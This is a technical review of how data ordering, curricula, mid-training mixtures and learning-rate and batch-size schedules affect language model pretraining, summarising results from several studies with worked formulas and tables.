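Take one plain gradient step on a batch from corpus A and one on a batch from corpus B, both with learning rate η. If each gradient stayed the same wherever the parameters were, the two steps would simply add up and their order would make no difference. But the step on A moves the parameters by −η g_A, and this changes the gradient on B. Write H_B for the matrix of second derivatives of B's loss, which gives the rate at which each number in B's gradient changes as each parameter increases. After the step on A, the gradient on B is approximately g_B − η H_B g_A. Starting from parameters θ, the two orders therefore lead to

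A then B: θ − η g_A − η g_B + η² H_B g_A

B then A: θ − η g_A − η g_B + η² H_A g_B

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

difference = η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Suppose a model has a single parameter w, and its loss is ½w² on corpus A and ½(w − 1)² on corpus B. The loss on A is lowest at w = 0, and the loss on B is lowest at w = 1. If w starts at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, one gradient step on A followed by one on B gives w = 0.505, while the reverse order gives 0.495. In both cases, w ends slightly closer to the best value for the corpus that came last.

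The gap is only 0.01, but sorting a whole run moves each document past thousands of others. Reversing a run of 10,000 updates swaps almost 50 million pairs of updates, although later training erases much of the effect of the early swaps.

A changing learning rate has a much stronger effect. If the first step uses the rate η₁ and the second uses η₂, the difference becomes

difference = (η₁ − η₂)(g_B − g_A) + η₁η₂ (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

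With learning rates of 0.1 and then 0.01, the same example ends at 0.456 for A then B and at 0.545 for B then A. The corpus that comes first now has the advantage, and the gap is about nine times as large. A falling learning rate therefore works against a developer who saves the best text for last in the hope that the model will remember it better.

### How much runs differ by chance

Two runs with the same data and settings still differ if they have different random seeds. The seeds determine the model's starting parameters and how the data is shuffled. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) measured this variation with ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Every run used about 300 billion tokens from the Pile.

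Average accuracy was fairly consistent across runs. On four tests where the models did better than chance, only two of the 50 runs ended more than two standard deviations from the average for their model size. Both were runs of 410-million-parameter models in which the loss had spiked during training. Individual answers varied much more. Agreement between runs settled at about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

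These runs differed in both their starting parameters and their shuffling, so shuffling alone may account for only part of the variation. Experiments on ordering usually compare one sorted run with one shuffled run, so a small gap between them could easily come from the random seed.

### Saving the best text for last

The most informative test of sorting by quality comes from Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens of filtered web text. A classifier had scored each document by its resemblance to a set of instruction data and popular explanations from an online forum. The team compared shuffled text with text in ascending order (worst to best) and, in some cases, descending order. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks:

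| Learning rate | Shuffled | Ascending | Descending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 47.8% | 49.4% | 45.8% |
| Cosine | 49.1% | 49.7% | 47.6% |
| Warmup-stable-decay | 50.6% | 50.3% | – |

Ascending order gained 1.6 points with a constant learning rate, 0.6 with a cosine schedule and nothing with warmup-stable-decay. Based on the number of questions in the eight tests, the difference between two averages has a standard error of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 points, and the team reports no repeated runs, so only the gain at a constant rate is reasonably clear. That gain came entirely from two sets of school science questions, and average accuracy on the other six tests fell slightly.

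The pattern is clearer in validation loss. The team lengthened the decay from nothing to 37% of the run, and separately lowered the final learning rate. Both changes steadily reduced the advantage of ascending order. The held-out text consisted of the documents with the highest quality scores, which closely resemble the data at the end of the ascending run. Some of the advantage at a constant learning rate may come from this match rather than from better learning in general.

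### The learning rate as a hidden weight

Luo and colleagues explain the result by treating the learning rate as a weight on each document. A document seen when the rate is a tenth of its peak has about a tenth of the immediate effect it would have at the peak. Sorting documents from worst to best puts the best ones at the end of the run, when the rate is low. Under a cosine schedule that ends near zero, the average rate over the last tenth of the run is less than 1% of the peak. Under a warmup-stable-decay schedule that uses the team's decay curve over the last 18% of the run, it is about 16%.

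Keeping the learning rate high does not solve the problem by itself, because decay also removes noise. Each batch moves the parameters partly in a useful direction and partly in a random one, and smaller steps let the random parts cancel out. On shuffled text, the model trained with warmup-stable-decay scored 2.8 points higher than the one trained at a constant rate. Sorting improved the score by less than this, so the sorted run at a constant rate still did worse than the shuffled run with ordinary decay.

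A simple model in the paper shows the trade-off. Each of M documents pulls two parameters towards its own target. In one direction, the targets approach the ideal point at a steady pace as quality improves, from a starting distance of L. In the other, they scatter at random. Lowering the learning rate over the last T documents has the effect of averaging their targets, which gives, apart from constant factors,

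loss ≈ L² × (T²/M² + 1/T)

The first term grows with T because a longer decay averages in worse documents, and the second shrinks because a longer average cancels more noise. With a million documents, a decay over the last tenth of them gives a loss of about 0.01 L², while a decay over the last hundredth gives 0.0002 L². The model is designed so that sorting helps, since only the best documents point to the right answer and a shuffled run can only approach the answer given by the average document.

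### Milder decay and checkpoint averaging

One remedy is to lower the learning rate less during training. The best final rate was close to zero for shuffled text, but about a third of the peak for text in ascending order. With that final rate, the sorted run beat the best shuffled run.

The other remedy is to keep the rate constant and average the parameters of the last few checkpoints. Averaging cancels noise much as decay does, but the best documents still get full-sized updates. Luo and colleagues averaged the last six checkpoints, giving later ones more weight:

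| Method | Shuffled | Ascending |
|---|---|---|
| Warmup-stable-decay | 50.6% | 50.3% |
| Constant rate with checkpoint averaging | 49.9% | 51.0% |

With averaging, sorted data scored one point higher than shuffled data. But the sorted run was only 0.4 points ahead of the best shuffled run, because shuffled data does better with learning-rate decay. The paper's main result, a gain of 1.64% over shuffling with ordinary decay, came from combining ascending order, milder decay and averaging. The team chose among several final learning rates using the same benchmarks on which it reported the gain, which tends to overstate the gain.

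The remedies also worked on web text that no quality classifier had filtered. Sorting with averaging scored 47.1%, compared with 46.0% for shuffling with ordinary decay. Adding milder decay reduced the score to 46.4%, so the best combination depends on the data. In a two-stage run that ended with 5 billion tokens of better text, sorting within both stages, combined with averaging, gained 1.2 points, but sorting only the last stage gained nothing.

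The choice of quality score matters more than either remedy, and sorting by the wrong score can be worse than not sorting at all. When the team sorted the filtered text by a different score, which rates documents by their similarity to benchmark tasks, the best result was 49.5%, compared with 50.6% for shuffling the same text and using ordinary decay.

### Finding the best position in a run

In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) studied where in a training run valuable text helps the model most. They used the re-evaluation curve, which plots a finished model's loss on each batch it trained on, in the original order. In practice the curve has a valley, where the model has retained the batches better than others, and they predicted that valuable text would help most if placed there.

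They tested this with 610-million-parameter models trained on 50 billion tokens. Nine-tenths of the tokens were general text without GitHub code, and the other tenth was a blend containing 30% GitHub code. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models, each with the code blend in a different tenth of the run, and measured the loss on held-out text from the blend.

The best position for the code blend was always at the lowest part of the curve. When the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of the run, the best position was just before the drop. Ordinary training loss fell quickly after the drop, so a developer guided by it might have placed the code blend there and lost most of the benefit. When the learning rate fell linearly to zero, the best position was the last tenth of the run, although the curve turned upward in the final steps.

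All 30 placements beat training on general text alone. But under each schedule, only the best position did better than spreading the code blend evenly through the run. Concentrating valuable text in the wrong place therefore helps less than shuffling it throughout the run.

The best position for the code blend was also where replacing general text with code raised the loss on general text most. Both corpora benefit from the part of the run that the model retains best, and giving it to one denies it to the other. Order can thus cause a kind of displacement even when each corpus's token count stays the same.

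### The optimiser's memory

Bergsma and colleagues trace the valley to AdamW, the most common optimiser for language models. At each step, AdamW adds a new update and also shrinks the existing parameters slightly, which is called weight decay. If λ is the strength of the weight decay, each step multiplies the existing parameters by 1 − ηλ. An update made at step i therefore contributes to the final parameters in proportion to

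ηᵢ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × (1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

where T is the last step. At a constant rate, the model in effect averages its updates over roughly the last 1/(ηλ) steps. The next table applies the formula to an invented run of 10,000 steps in which this memory is 1,000 steps long at the peak rate. A value of 1 means the full effect of an update at the peak rate, with no shrinking afterwards.

| Step | Constant rate | Rate cut to 1% after step 7,000 |
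|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| 6,000 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| 7,000 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| 8,500 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

At a constant learning rate, the last documents have the most influence, which fits the success of ascending order in that setting. Cutting the rate makes later updates tiny and nearly stops earlier updates from shrinking further, so the documents just before the cut have the most influence.

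These weights alone do not predict the whole curve, because an early update also loses value as the parameters it was computed for change. The team therefore multiplies a power of the weight by a power of the fraction of the run completed when the model saw the batch. They fitted this correction to models with 111 million parameters, and the predicted curves for models of up to 3.3 billion parameters had a correlation of about 0.98 with the measured ones. This lets a developer estimate the best position before training starts. Developers cannot use the curves to choose between learning-rate schedules, however, because a lower point on one schedule's curve did not reliably mean a better result than a higher point on another's.

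The team also tested the method on a 3.9-billion-parameter model that had finished training on 900 billion tokens. They trained it on 18 billion more, including a block of 1.3 billion tokens rich in mathematics. Placing the block halfway through this extra training worked better than placing it at the end at all three learning rates they tried. The effects were small, and at the highest rate the model ended up worse at mathematical text than before the extra training. The optimiser's memory may also explain why Meta's largest Llama 3 model gained nothing from ending its training on mathematics problems. The team estimates that this last stage lasted only about three updates, at a learning rate close to zero.

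Differences in data and testing could explain why the last tenth worked well under a straight-line decay in one study, while another found that decay wastes text at the end. Bergsma and colleagues concentrated a kind of text that the model saw nowhere else and measured the loss on that same kind. Luo and colleagues sorted web pages that already resembled one another and mostly tested general abilities. The benefit of having seen text recently can outweigh a low learning rate when the text is distinctive and the test matches it, but can be small when the pages are similar and the test is general.

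### Sorting from easy to hard

Many curricula sort by difficulty instead of quality. For *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), the largest study of this kind, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues trained more than 200 models, mostly with 500 million parameters and on 10 billion tokens. They used six measures of difficulty, including the length of a document, the variety of its vocabulary and how well it compresses. They tried strict sorting, a gradual shift from easier to harder groups, and repeated sweeps from easy to hard.

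Sorted runs were usually ahead in the early and middle parts of training, and the successful ones reached the shuffled run's best score in 18% to 45% fewer steps. The lead often shrank by the end. The most lasting gains came from using a curriculum as a first phase and then training on shuffled text. With vocabulary variety as the measure, the gains over shuffling throughout were:

| Parameters | Sorted tokens | Shuffled tokens afterwards | Gain |
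|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | up to 10 billion | 10 billion | 3.5% |
| 0.5 billion | up to 10 billion | over 90 billion | 3.1% |
| 1 billion | up to 20 billion | 10 billion | 2.1% |
| 3 billion | 20 billion | 20 billion | 2.0% |

Two of the checks are evidence that sorting has a real effect. The team ran the baseline and six successful settings three times each, and the ranges of results for the sorted and shuffled runs overlapped little. They also took the text that a sorted run had used before its best checkpoint, shuffled it and trained a new model on it. This model beat the ordinary shuffled run but not the sorted one. Part of the benefit therefore came from leaving out the most difficult documents, and part from the order.

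The size of the gains is less certain. Several of the eight benchmarks were too hard for the smallest models. A typical small model scored 19% on ARC-Challenge and 18% on OpenBookQA, where guessing would give 25%, and 49% on WinoGrande, where guessing would give 50%. Changes in the average score may therefore partly reflect guessing. The team also often compared the best checkpoint from each run, which favors scores that are high by chance.

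The learning rate is another problem. Zhang and colleagues state that they used a fixed rate of 0.0002, although Luo and colleagues list the study among those with a cosine schedule. A fixed rate would help explain why sorting worked, but 0.0002 is also low for a model of this size. In a separate test by Luo and colleagues with 500-million-parameter models, shuffled training scored 38.8% with a peak rate of 0.0001 and 45.1% with 0.003. Sweeping from poor to good text three times gained 0.5 points over shuffling at the low rate and lost 0.4 at the high one. Some curricula may partly compensate for a low learning rate, which a developer could simply raise instead.

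### Difficulty, source and model size

Sorting by difficulty also changes which corpora the model sees at each stage. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) sorted the Pile by how common its words are, by the age at which people usually learn them, and by the variety of its verbs. Sorting by word frequency moved program code and technical forums to the start, medical abstracts to the middle and general web pages to the end. The effect of such a curriculum could come from the order of difficulty, the order of the sources or both. Sorting only within each source would separate the two effects, but the experiment did not include such runs.

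They trained models with 14 to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens in each order, and one-billion-parameter models in two of the orders. Shuffled training produced noisier gradients in the smallest models. Late in training, it also distorted the output layer in models of up to 160 million parameters. This layer turns the network's internal state into word probabilities. Sorting reduced both problems but made little difference at 410 million parameters. This fits the results of van der Wal and colleagues, whose shuffled models lost accuracy late in training at every size except 410 million parameters. Sorting seems to have eased a problem that larger models did not have with this much training.

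The grammar tests show a similar pattern. The next table compares sorted with shuffled training on two of the tests with the largest differences. One is about questions beginning with words such as "what", and the other is about phrases such as "at most":

| Parameters | Questions, sorted by verb variety | Quantity phrases, sorted by word frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | +12.2 points | −26.4 points |
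| 31 million | +18.7 points | −0.5 points |
| 70 million | +13.6 points | −31.7 points |
| 160 million | +1.2 points | −14.8 points |
| 410 million | −1.5 points | +3.5 points |

Elgaar and Amiri chose these tests because the differences stood out, so chance has probably exaggerated those differences. Both the help and the harm had disappeared at the largest size in the table.

The direction of the sort seems to matter in small models. Reversing the verb-variety order removed most of its advantage in average benchmark accuracy for a 31-million-parameter model.

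### Large gains on very small datasets

The largest reported gains come from repeated training on only 10 million words. In *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on shuffled text. They then scored each document by how closely its gradient matched the dataset's average gradient, a measure of how much training on that document helps with the rest. Using orders based on these scores, they trained new models for about ten passes over the text. Accuracy rose by up to 12.4 points in a RoBERTa-style model, which fills in missing words, and by up to 4.6 points in a Llama-style model.

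These figures are weak evidence about the effect of order. The 12.4-point gain came from discarding the less influential half of the documents in each pass and shuffling the rest, so it is an effect of selection. Among the sorted runs, neither ascending nor descending order of influence was consistently better. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come from putting similar documents in the same batch.

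The shuffled runs were also a weak baseline. On two of the three datasets, including the one with the 4.6-point gain, the shuffled Llama-style model ended training with a higher loss on held-out text than it had at the start, so almost any change that prevented this could have looked like a successful curriculum.

### When sorting beats shuffling

Sorting by quality can realistically be expected to raise the average accuracy of a model with one or two billion parameters by 0.4 to 1.6 points over a well-tuned shuffled run. This gain requires a reliable quality score and a learning rate that stays fairly high to the end, preferably with checkpoint averaging. With an ordinary decay to nearly zero, shuffling does about as well and is less risky, because it limits the damage from a misleading score or a badly placed block of good text. Larger gains come mainly from small models, low learning rates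 or repeated passes over little text, where the shuffled run left more room for improvement. None of the sorting experiments used a model with more than three billion parameters, so it is unknown whether even a one-point gain would persist at larger scales.

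## When to bring in the most valuable data

Few developers sort single documents. Most start with a mixture of mainly web text and save their most valuable text for mid-training.

### A recent recipe

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe such a run in unusual detail, because the Allen Institute for AI released the training data and code along with the models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. Pretraining took 5.9 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 5.5 trillion for the larger. Mid-training took another 100 billion, less than 2% of the total, and changed the mixture almost completely:

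| Text | Pretraining | Mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 76.1% | 27.5% |
| Scientific documents | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Code | 6.9% | 20.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.4% | 19.2% |
| Questions and answers | – | 13.9% |
| Worked reasoning | – | 8.3% |
| Instructions with answers | – | 6.1% |

A third stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens then taught the models to use long documents, with mid-training text mixed in.

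Pretraining contained about 200 billion tokens of mathematical text and mid-training only 19 billion, so the models saw most of their mathematics early. Mathematics made up a larger share of the mid-training data and took a different form there, since language models had written or rewritten all of the mathematical text in that stage.

The team gives two reasons for holding valuable text back. A source of a few billion tokens is too small to make a difference in a training run of six trillion. And text written as tasks, such as questions with answers, changes benchmark scores so much that it could hide the effects of other sources.

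In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how large that second effect can be. They made two copies of a 1.9-billion-parameter model partway through training, just before the learning rate began to fall. Both copies then trained on natural text with extra books, papers and encyclopedias, but one also got 7% instruction data. The copy with instruction data scored 51.2% on MMLU, compared with 43.8% for the other, and 28.9% on the word problems of GSM8K, compared with 12.8%. It scored 5 points lower on HellaSwag, which tests understanding of everyday scenes. Some of the apparent benefit of late data probably comes from practice with the format of the tests.

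Ettinger and colleagues also tried last stages that leaned heavily one way. The scores are averages over groups of benchmarks:

| Last 100 billion tokens | Science, multiple choice | Other multiple choice | Written answers | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without mathematics, code and reasoning | 66.3 | 78.1 | 72.5 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| Without question-answer and instruction data | 62.5 | 69.6 | 65.9 | 60.8 | 35.6 |
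| Final mixture | 66.4 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 57.3 | 31.2 |

Leaving out mathematics and code barely raised scores on the other tests, so extra web pages and question-answer text must have been nearly useless by that point. Leaving out the question-answer and instruction data lowered scores on general questions by 4 to 8 points and raised scores on mathematics and code by about 4. These differences are probably not due to chance, since two mid-training runs of the larger model that differed only in their random seed ended about 1.3 points apart in mathematics.

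In another pair of runs, removing both the worked reasoning and the instruction data lowered the average score from 50.7 to 48.8, and scores fell in every group of tests.

Small details of the last stage can matter too. When the team kept the special tokens that mark conversation turns in its instruction data, the model began to produce them in its answers. The grading program could then no longer find the answers, and the model's GSM8K score fell from 49 to 0. The tokens had never appeared in pretraining, and marking the turns with ordinary text instead did little harm.

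All these comparisons change what goes into the last stage. They do not show whether the same text would have helped more earlier. They also do not show whether the web pages in the last stage help with mathematics and code or only take up room. Ettinger and colleagues kept the web pages to avoid moving too far from the pretraining mixture.

### General text that helps the target

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that mixing general text into the last stage of training can improve the model on that stage's target text. They trained models with 150 million parameters for 4 billion tokens, with only 4 million distinct tokens of target text. The target was mathematical web pages (FineMath), program code (StarCoder) or instructions with answers (Flan). The standard run trained on general web pages first and then on the target text alone, repeated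 as many times as worked best. The alternative mixed fresh web pages into the last stage and shortened the first stage to keep the total the same. This method, called replay, is commonly used to keep a model from forgetting what it learned earlier, but Kotha and Liang measured only the loss on held-out target text.

They express gains as data efficiency. First they train a reference method on different amounts of target text and fit a curve that gives its loss for each amount. They then read the curve backwards, to find how much target text the reference method would need to match a given loss:

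data efficiency = (target text needed to match the new method's loss) / (target text needed to match the old method's loss)

Suppose the reference method reaches a loss of 3.0 with 4 million target tokens and 2.9 with 8 million. If the old method ends at 3.0 and the new one at 2.9, the new method has a data efficiency of 2. A small change in loss can produce a large data efficiency where the loss curve is flat, as with the token equivalents that Chang and colleagues used for languages.

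| Target text | Replay in fine-tuning | Replay in mid-training | Replay in mid-training, with some target text earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |
| FineMath | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| StarCoder | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

An illustration in the paper credits the 1.87 and 2.06 to FineMath, but the text gives them to Flan.

The columns have different starting points. In the fine-tuning runs, the learning rate fell along a cosine curve in the first stage, then rose and fell again in the second, which began with a fresh optimiser. This imitates a developer adapting somebody else's finished model. The mid-training runs used a single warmup-stable-decay schedule across both stages. Without any replay, switching to this schedule brought a data efficiency of 2.77 for Flan, 6.37 for FineMath and 9.92 for StarCoder. The length of the decay mattered even more. For FineMath, lowering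 the rate over the last tenth of the run was 28 times as efficient as lowering it over the whole run. The gains from replay are modest by comparison.

For the last column, Kotha and Liang also moved part of the target text into the first stage. This more than doubled the gain for Flan but did not increase it for code. It also made replay less important. When three-quarters of the code came in the first stage, replay no longer helped and sometimes hurt.

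They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters on two subjects they expected to be rare in the original training data. On demonstrations of web navigation, the model reached 32.9% accuracy without replay, and replaying general instruction data raised this by up to 4.5%. On 200 million tokens of Basque, replaying English-centred web text raised accuracy on a Basque common-sense test by up to 2%. The replayed text was added to the full target text, which made these runs longer, so some of the gain could come from the additional training. A wide range of replay shares helped with Basque, so that result is less likely to be luck.

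Kotha and Liang suggest that replay works because it slightly reduces the instability caused by the first few updates on unfamiliar text, and because it makes the model less likely to overfit to the quirks of a small, repeated corpus. The second reason fits experiments by Sedova and colleagues, in which fresh general text seemed to delay overfitting.

### Data and learning rate together

Mixing general text into the last stage of training, known as replay, changes the learning rate at which the model sees the target text. If half of the last stage is general text, the model takes twice as long to get through the same amount of target text, so that text has to enter earlier, when the learning rate may still be higher.

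*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) isolates this effect in more than 250 runs. The main model, with 630 million parameters, first trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens, of which 10%, 25% or 48% came from FineMath. Within each comparison, the total number of tokens and the amount of FineMath stayed fixed. The model never saw the same FineMath text twice, which largely rules out overfitting to repeated text as an explanation.

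Let T be the number of updates in this continued run, α the overall share of target text and γ the share in the last stage. The two-stage schedule uses no target text at first and then jumps to γ. For the amount of target text to come out right, the jump must happen at update

T × (1 − α/γ)

The other schedule raises the share steadily from zero, reaching γ at the end. The share averages only half of γ, so the schedule must run twice as long and starts at T × (1 − 2α/γ).

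The team combined these with three learning-rate schedules: constant, falling throughout the continued run, and falling only from the moment the target text enters. The next table works out what the two-stage schedule implies when α is 10% and the falling rates end at zero. The last three columns give the average learning rate on target text, as a percentage of the peak:

| Share in the last stage | Target text enters after | Rate falls throughout | Rate falls from entry | Constant rate |
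|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% of the run | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| 50% | 80% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 25% | 60% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 10% | the start | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Mixing raises the learning rate on the target text only in the third column, where the rate falls throughout, and only there did it give a lower final loss than a last stage of pure FineMath. Kotha and Liang had also found that mixing helped under this schedule. With a constant rate the ranking reversed, and pure FineMath at the very end gave the lowest loss the team measured. Pure FineMath also did better, at all three amounts tested, when the decay began as FineMath was introduced. The reversal under a constant rate appeared again in a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion parameters.

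Mixing therefore partly made up for a poor learning-rate schedule. At the same share of target text, loss was lower when the learning rate began to decay as the target text was introduced than when it decayed throughout training, even when the team picked the share that worked best for decay throughout.

### When the decay should begin

Starting the learning-rate decay when the target text entered was not ideal either. It beat a constant rate in the 630-million-parameter model but did worse than one in the mixture-of-experts model. The team therefore held each data schedule fixed and varied the length of the final decay. In all 19 sweeps, the best decay covered only the last 10% to 40% of the training that remained after the target text entered.

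| Model | Abrupt entry | Gradual entry |
|---|---|---|
| 630 million parameters | last 40% | last 20% |
| Mixture of experts, 3 billion | last 20% | last 10% |

Gradual entry takes twice as long to add the same amount of text, so both columns correspond to about the same number of updates. In the smaller model's run with 2.1 billion tokens of FineMath at the end, the learning rate would stay at its peak until about 0.8 billion tokens were left. The settings that worked best for the mixture-of-experts model stayed the same in continued runs of different lengths, and when code replaced FineMath.

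A mixture-of-experts model has to spread its tokens evenly over its experts. An abrupt switch to the new data upset this balance sharply for a while, but a gradual switch largely avoided the problem. However, when the decay began as the new data entered, the abrupt switch gave lower losses on both FineMath and web text.

### Why the ranking reverses

A simplified model in the paper reproduces the reversal. It treats a language model as a set of features, some of which both kinds of text train, some only general text and some only target text. Both kinds of text train the shared features equally, so the data schedule matters only for the target's own features. Write η(s) for the learning rate at step s, and let

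R(s) = the sum of (learning rate × share of target text) from step s to the end

The final loss from one of the target's own features is then

a × e^(−2λR(0)) + c × (the sum over all steps s of η(s)² × e^(−2λR(s)))

where λ measures how strongly target text trains the feature, and a and c are constants. The first term is what the model has not yet learned, and it shrinks as the target text gets more total learning rate. The second is noise. Every update jolts the feature at random, including updates on general text, and only later updates on target text can calm it down again.

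With a constant rate, moving the target text does not change R(0), so the first term stays the same. Placing all the target text at the end makes R(s) as large as possible for every earlier step, which removes the most noise. Pure target text at the end is therefore the best schedule.

With a falling rate, moving some target text earlier increases R(0), because the text meets a higher rate. The model learns more and calms the noise from before that point more thoroughly, but it has less target text left to deal with noise that comes later. The paper proves that all target text at the end stops being optimal once the rate falls by more than about 37% over the run, provided the target text is scarce enough. If the run is also long and the features follow a power law, the best schedule has three stages: general text alone, a mixture whose target share grows as the rate falls, and target text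 alone. In the middle stage

share of target text = C × η^(−2(b − 1)/(b + 1))

where C is a constant and b, which is greater than 1, depends on the features. If b is 2, the exponent is −2/3, so the share quadruples while the rate falls to an eighth.

In the same model, the decay should wait because noise builds up in the target's own features during the long stretch of general text, and removing it takes strong updates on target text. A short decay then limits the noise those updates leave behind.

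This model differs from real training in many ways. It has no repeated text or overfitting, and nothing in its general text helps with the target's own features. The reversal occurs without any of these, so the learning rate is enough to explain it.

### Arriving late with a large share

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in an earlier comparison at Bilibili, the Chinese video company. They tested cosine and warmup-stable-decay learning-rate schedules, each with and without more curated text in the last 10% of training. Warmup-stable-decay with the curated text gave the best average score, 38.1. Under the cosine schedule, adding the curated text made the model slightly worse. In a separate test where the data did not change, the two schedules performed almost equally, so the advantage came from combining warmup-stable-decay with the curated text.

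Li and colleagues suspect that a model needs time to adapt to a new data mixture, and that the learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule is too low for it to do so. In the two schedules they illustrate, the learning rate ends at a tenth of its peak. When the last 10% of training begins, the cosine rate has already fallen to about 12% of the peak, while the other rate is only starting to fall.

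The same problem may explain a more puzzling result. In a study of mid-training, Liu and colleagues added code to a 128-billion-token training run on web pages, varying when the code entered and what share of the data it made up from then on. They fine-tuned the resulting models, which had 70 and 160 million parameters, on Python and measured their loss on it. When code entered after about 12 billion tokens, a share of 80% was best. When it entered after 105 billion, 80% was substantially worse than 10%, even though it gave the model about 18 billion tokens of code instead of 2.3 billion.

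Using a larger share of code also didn't make up for adding it late. Adding 10% code after 42 billion tokens gave better results than adding 20% after 63 billion, which gave better results than adding 30% after 84 billion, although the later starts supplied more code in total.

Liu and colleagues propose that models lose plasticity, the ability to adapt, as pretraining goes on. But their learning rate also fell during training, following a cosine curve to below a fifth of its peak by 105 billion tokens, so their runs cannot separate the two effects. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* provides evidence against training length alone as the explanation. In its runs, a model that had trained on 200 billion tokens still did best with a sudden switch to pure target text, as long as the learning rate stayed high. However, that model was four times as large as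 Liu and colleagues' larger one and had seen less text for its size, so some loss of plasticity remains possible.

Liu and colleagues also compared 20% code, starting after 12.6 billion tokens, with a complete switch to code after 83 billion. These are the losses of the 160-million-parameter model after fine-tuning:

| Code in the run | Loss on Python | Loss on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.314 | 5.254 |
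| 20% from 12.6 billion tokens | 2.134 | 5.079 |
| 100% from 83 billion tokens | 2.219 | 5.369 |

The mixed run scored better on both measures with about half as much code. But it also started far earlier, at a much higher learning rate, so the result does not show that mixing is better in itself.

The benefits were also narrow. In a one-billion-parameter model, including code in the mixture lowered the later loss on Python from 2.174 to 1.888, and including mathematics lowered the loss on GSM8K from 0.942 to 0.851. Instructions, general knowledge and better web pages changed the loss by at most 0.002 on any of the four fine-tuning sets. Specialized text helped most when it was closer to the fine-tuning data than ordinary web pages were.

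### Cleaner text and smaller batches

The learning rate is not the only control over how strongly a model learns from late text. Averaging the gradient over a larger batch also reduces noise, so growing the batch has much the same effect as lowering the rate. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, derive a scaling law that includes both batch size and data quality. They treat good text simply as text with less noise:

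loss ≈ 1/t^s + η × (the sum over earlier moments τ of K(t − τ) × noise(τ) / batch size(τ))

Here t is the amount of training so far, measured as updates times learning rate. The exponent s is small for tasks that are hard to learn. The factor K gives the weight that old noise still has:

K(u) = 1/(u + 1)^(2 − 1/β)

and β describes how quickly the model's features become less important. If β is 2, noise from 99 units before the end counts only a thousandth as much as noise at the very end.

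If the batch size and learning rate are constant, good text should therefore come at the end, where noise does the most harm. If the batch size instead follows the best growth schedule for tasks where noise is the main obstacle, the position of the good text makes no difference, because the large final batches already average out the noise. The law gives another reason why learning rate decay weakens the case for saving the best text for last.

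Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should change the batch size when they change the data. Their recipe cuts the batch when the good text arrives, keeps it small for a while to allow more updates, and then enlarges it to remove noise. They tested the cut on a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active for each token. The scores average 14 benchmarks:

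| Batch size in the continued run | Ordinary pretraining text | Curated text |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 32.6 | 46.7 |
| Grows to double | 33.8 | 47.7 |
| Cut to a quarter, then grows to double the original | 33.2 | 49.1 |

Cutting the batch size helped only when the data also improved. A run with a constant batch of half the size made more updates than any of these schedules but scored only 46.9 on the curated text.

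The full recipe, with a longer stretch of small batches, scored 51.5 over 108 billion tokens, compared with 49.8 for warmup-stable-decay and 48.5 for cosine. On public data, its lead over the best conventional schedule was 3.3 points in a 600-million-parameter model and 5.3 in the large one. Smaller batches at the same learning rate mean stronger updates per token, so part of this lead may come from the conventional schedules updating the model too weakly on the curated text. The recipe also took 10% to 20% more time because small batches use the hardware less efficiently.

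The law assumes that good and bad text teach the same thing, so it cannot describe a change of subject. It still leads to much the same advice as the model with separate features, which is to let the new text make strong updates first and reduce the noise afterwards.

### What the right timing depends on

The learning rate explains most of the disagreement, including part of Kotha and Liang's result. In their mid-training runs, the rate fell over the last 10% of training. Their 4 million target tokens were 0.1% of the run, so even 20 passes over them would have filled only the last 2% of training. Without replay, the model would have started on the target text when the rate had already fallen to a fifth of its peak. Replay and an earlier start both let the model train on that text at a higher rate.

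In Kotha and Liang's fine-tuning runs, the second stage had its own learning-rate cycle, which was adjusted to the stage's length, so replay did not move the target text to a higher rate. Replay still helped by up to 1.87 times, whereas in the joint-schedule experiments it brought no benefit when the decay matched the target text. The most likely reason is that Kotha and Liang's models trained repeatedly on the same 4 million tokens, while the models in the joint-schedule experiments saw billions of fresh ones.

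A developer who controls the whole run and has plenty of target text can therefore save it for the end, provided the learning rate stays high well after the text enters. In the larger K2-Horizon models, the rate fell mainly during mid-training, so the decay began at roughly the same time as the new data entered. The sweeps suggest that starting the decay later would work better for the target. If the rate must fall throughout the run, the target text should enter earlier, in a mixture. If the target text is so scarce that the model must repeat it many times, the last stage should still include general text under either schedule, unless much of the target text has already appeared in pretraining.

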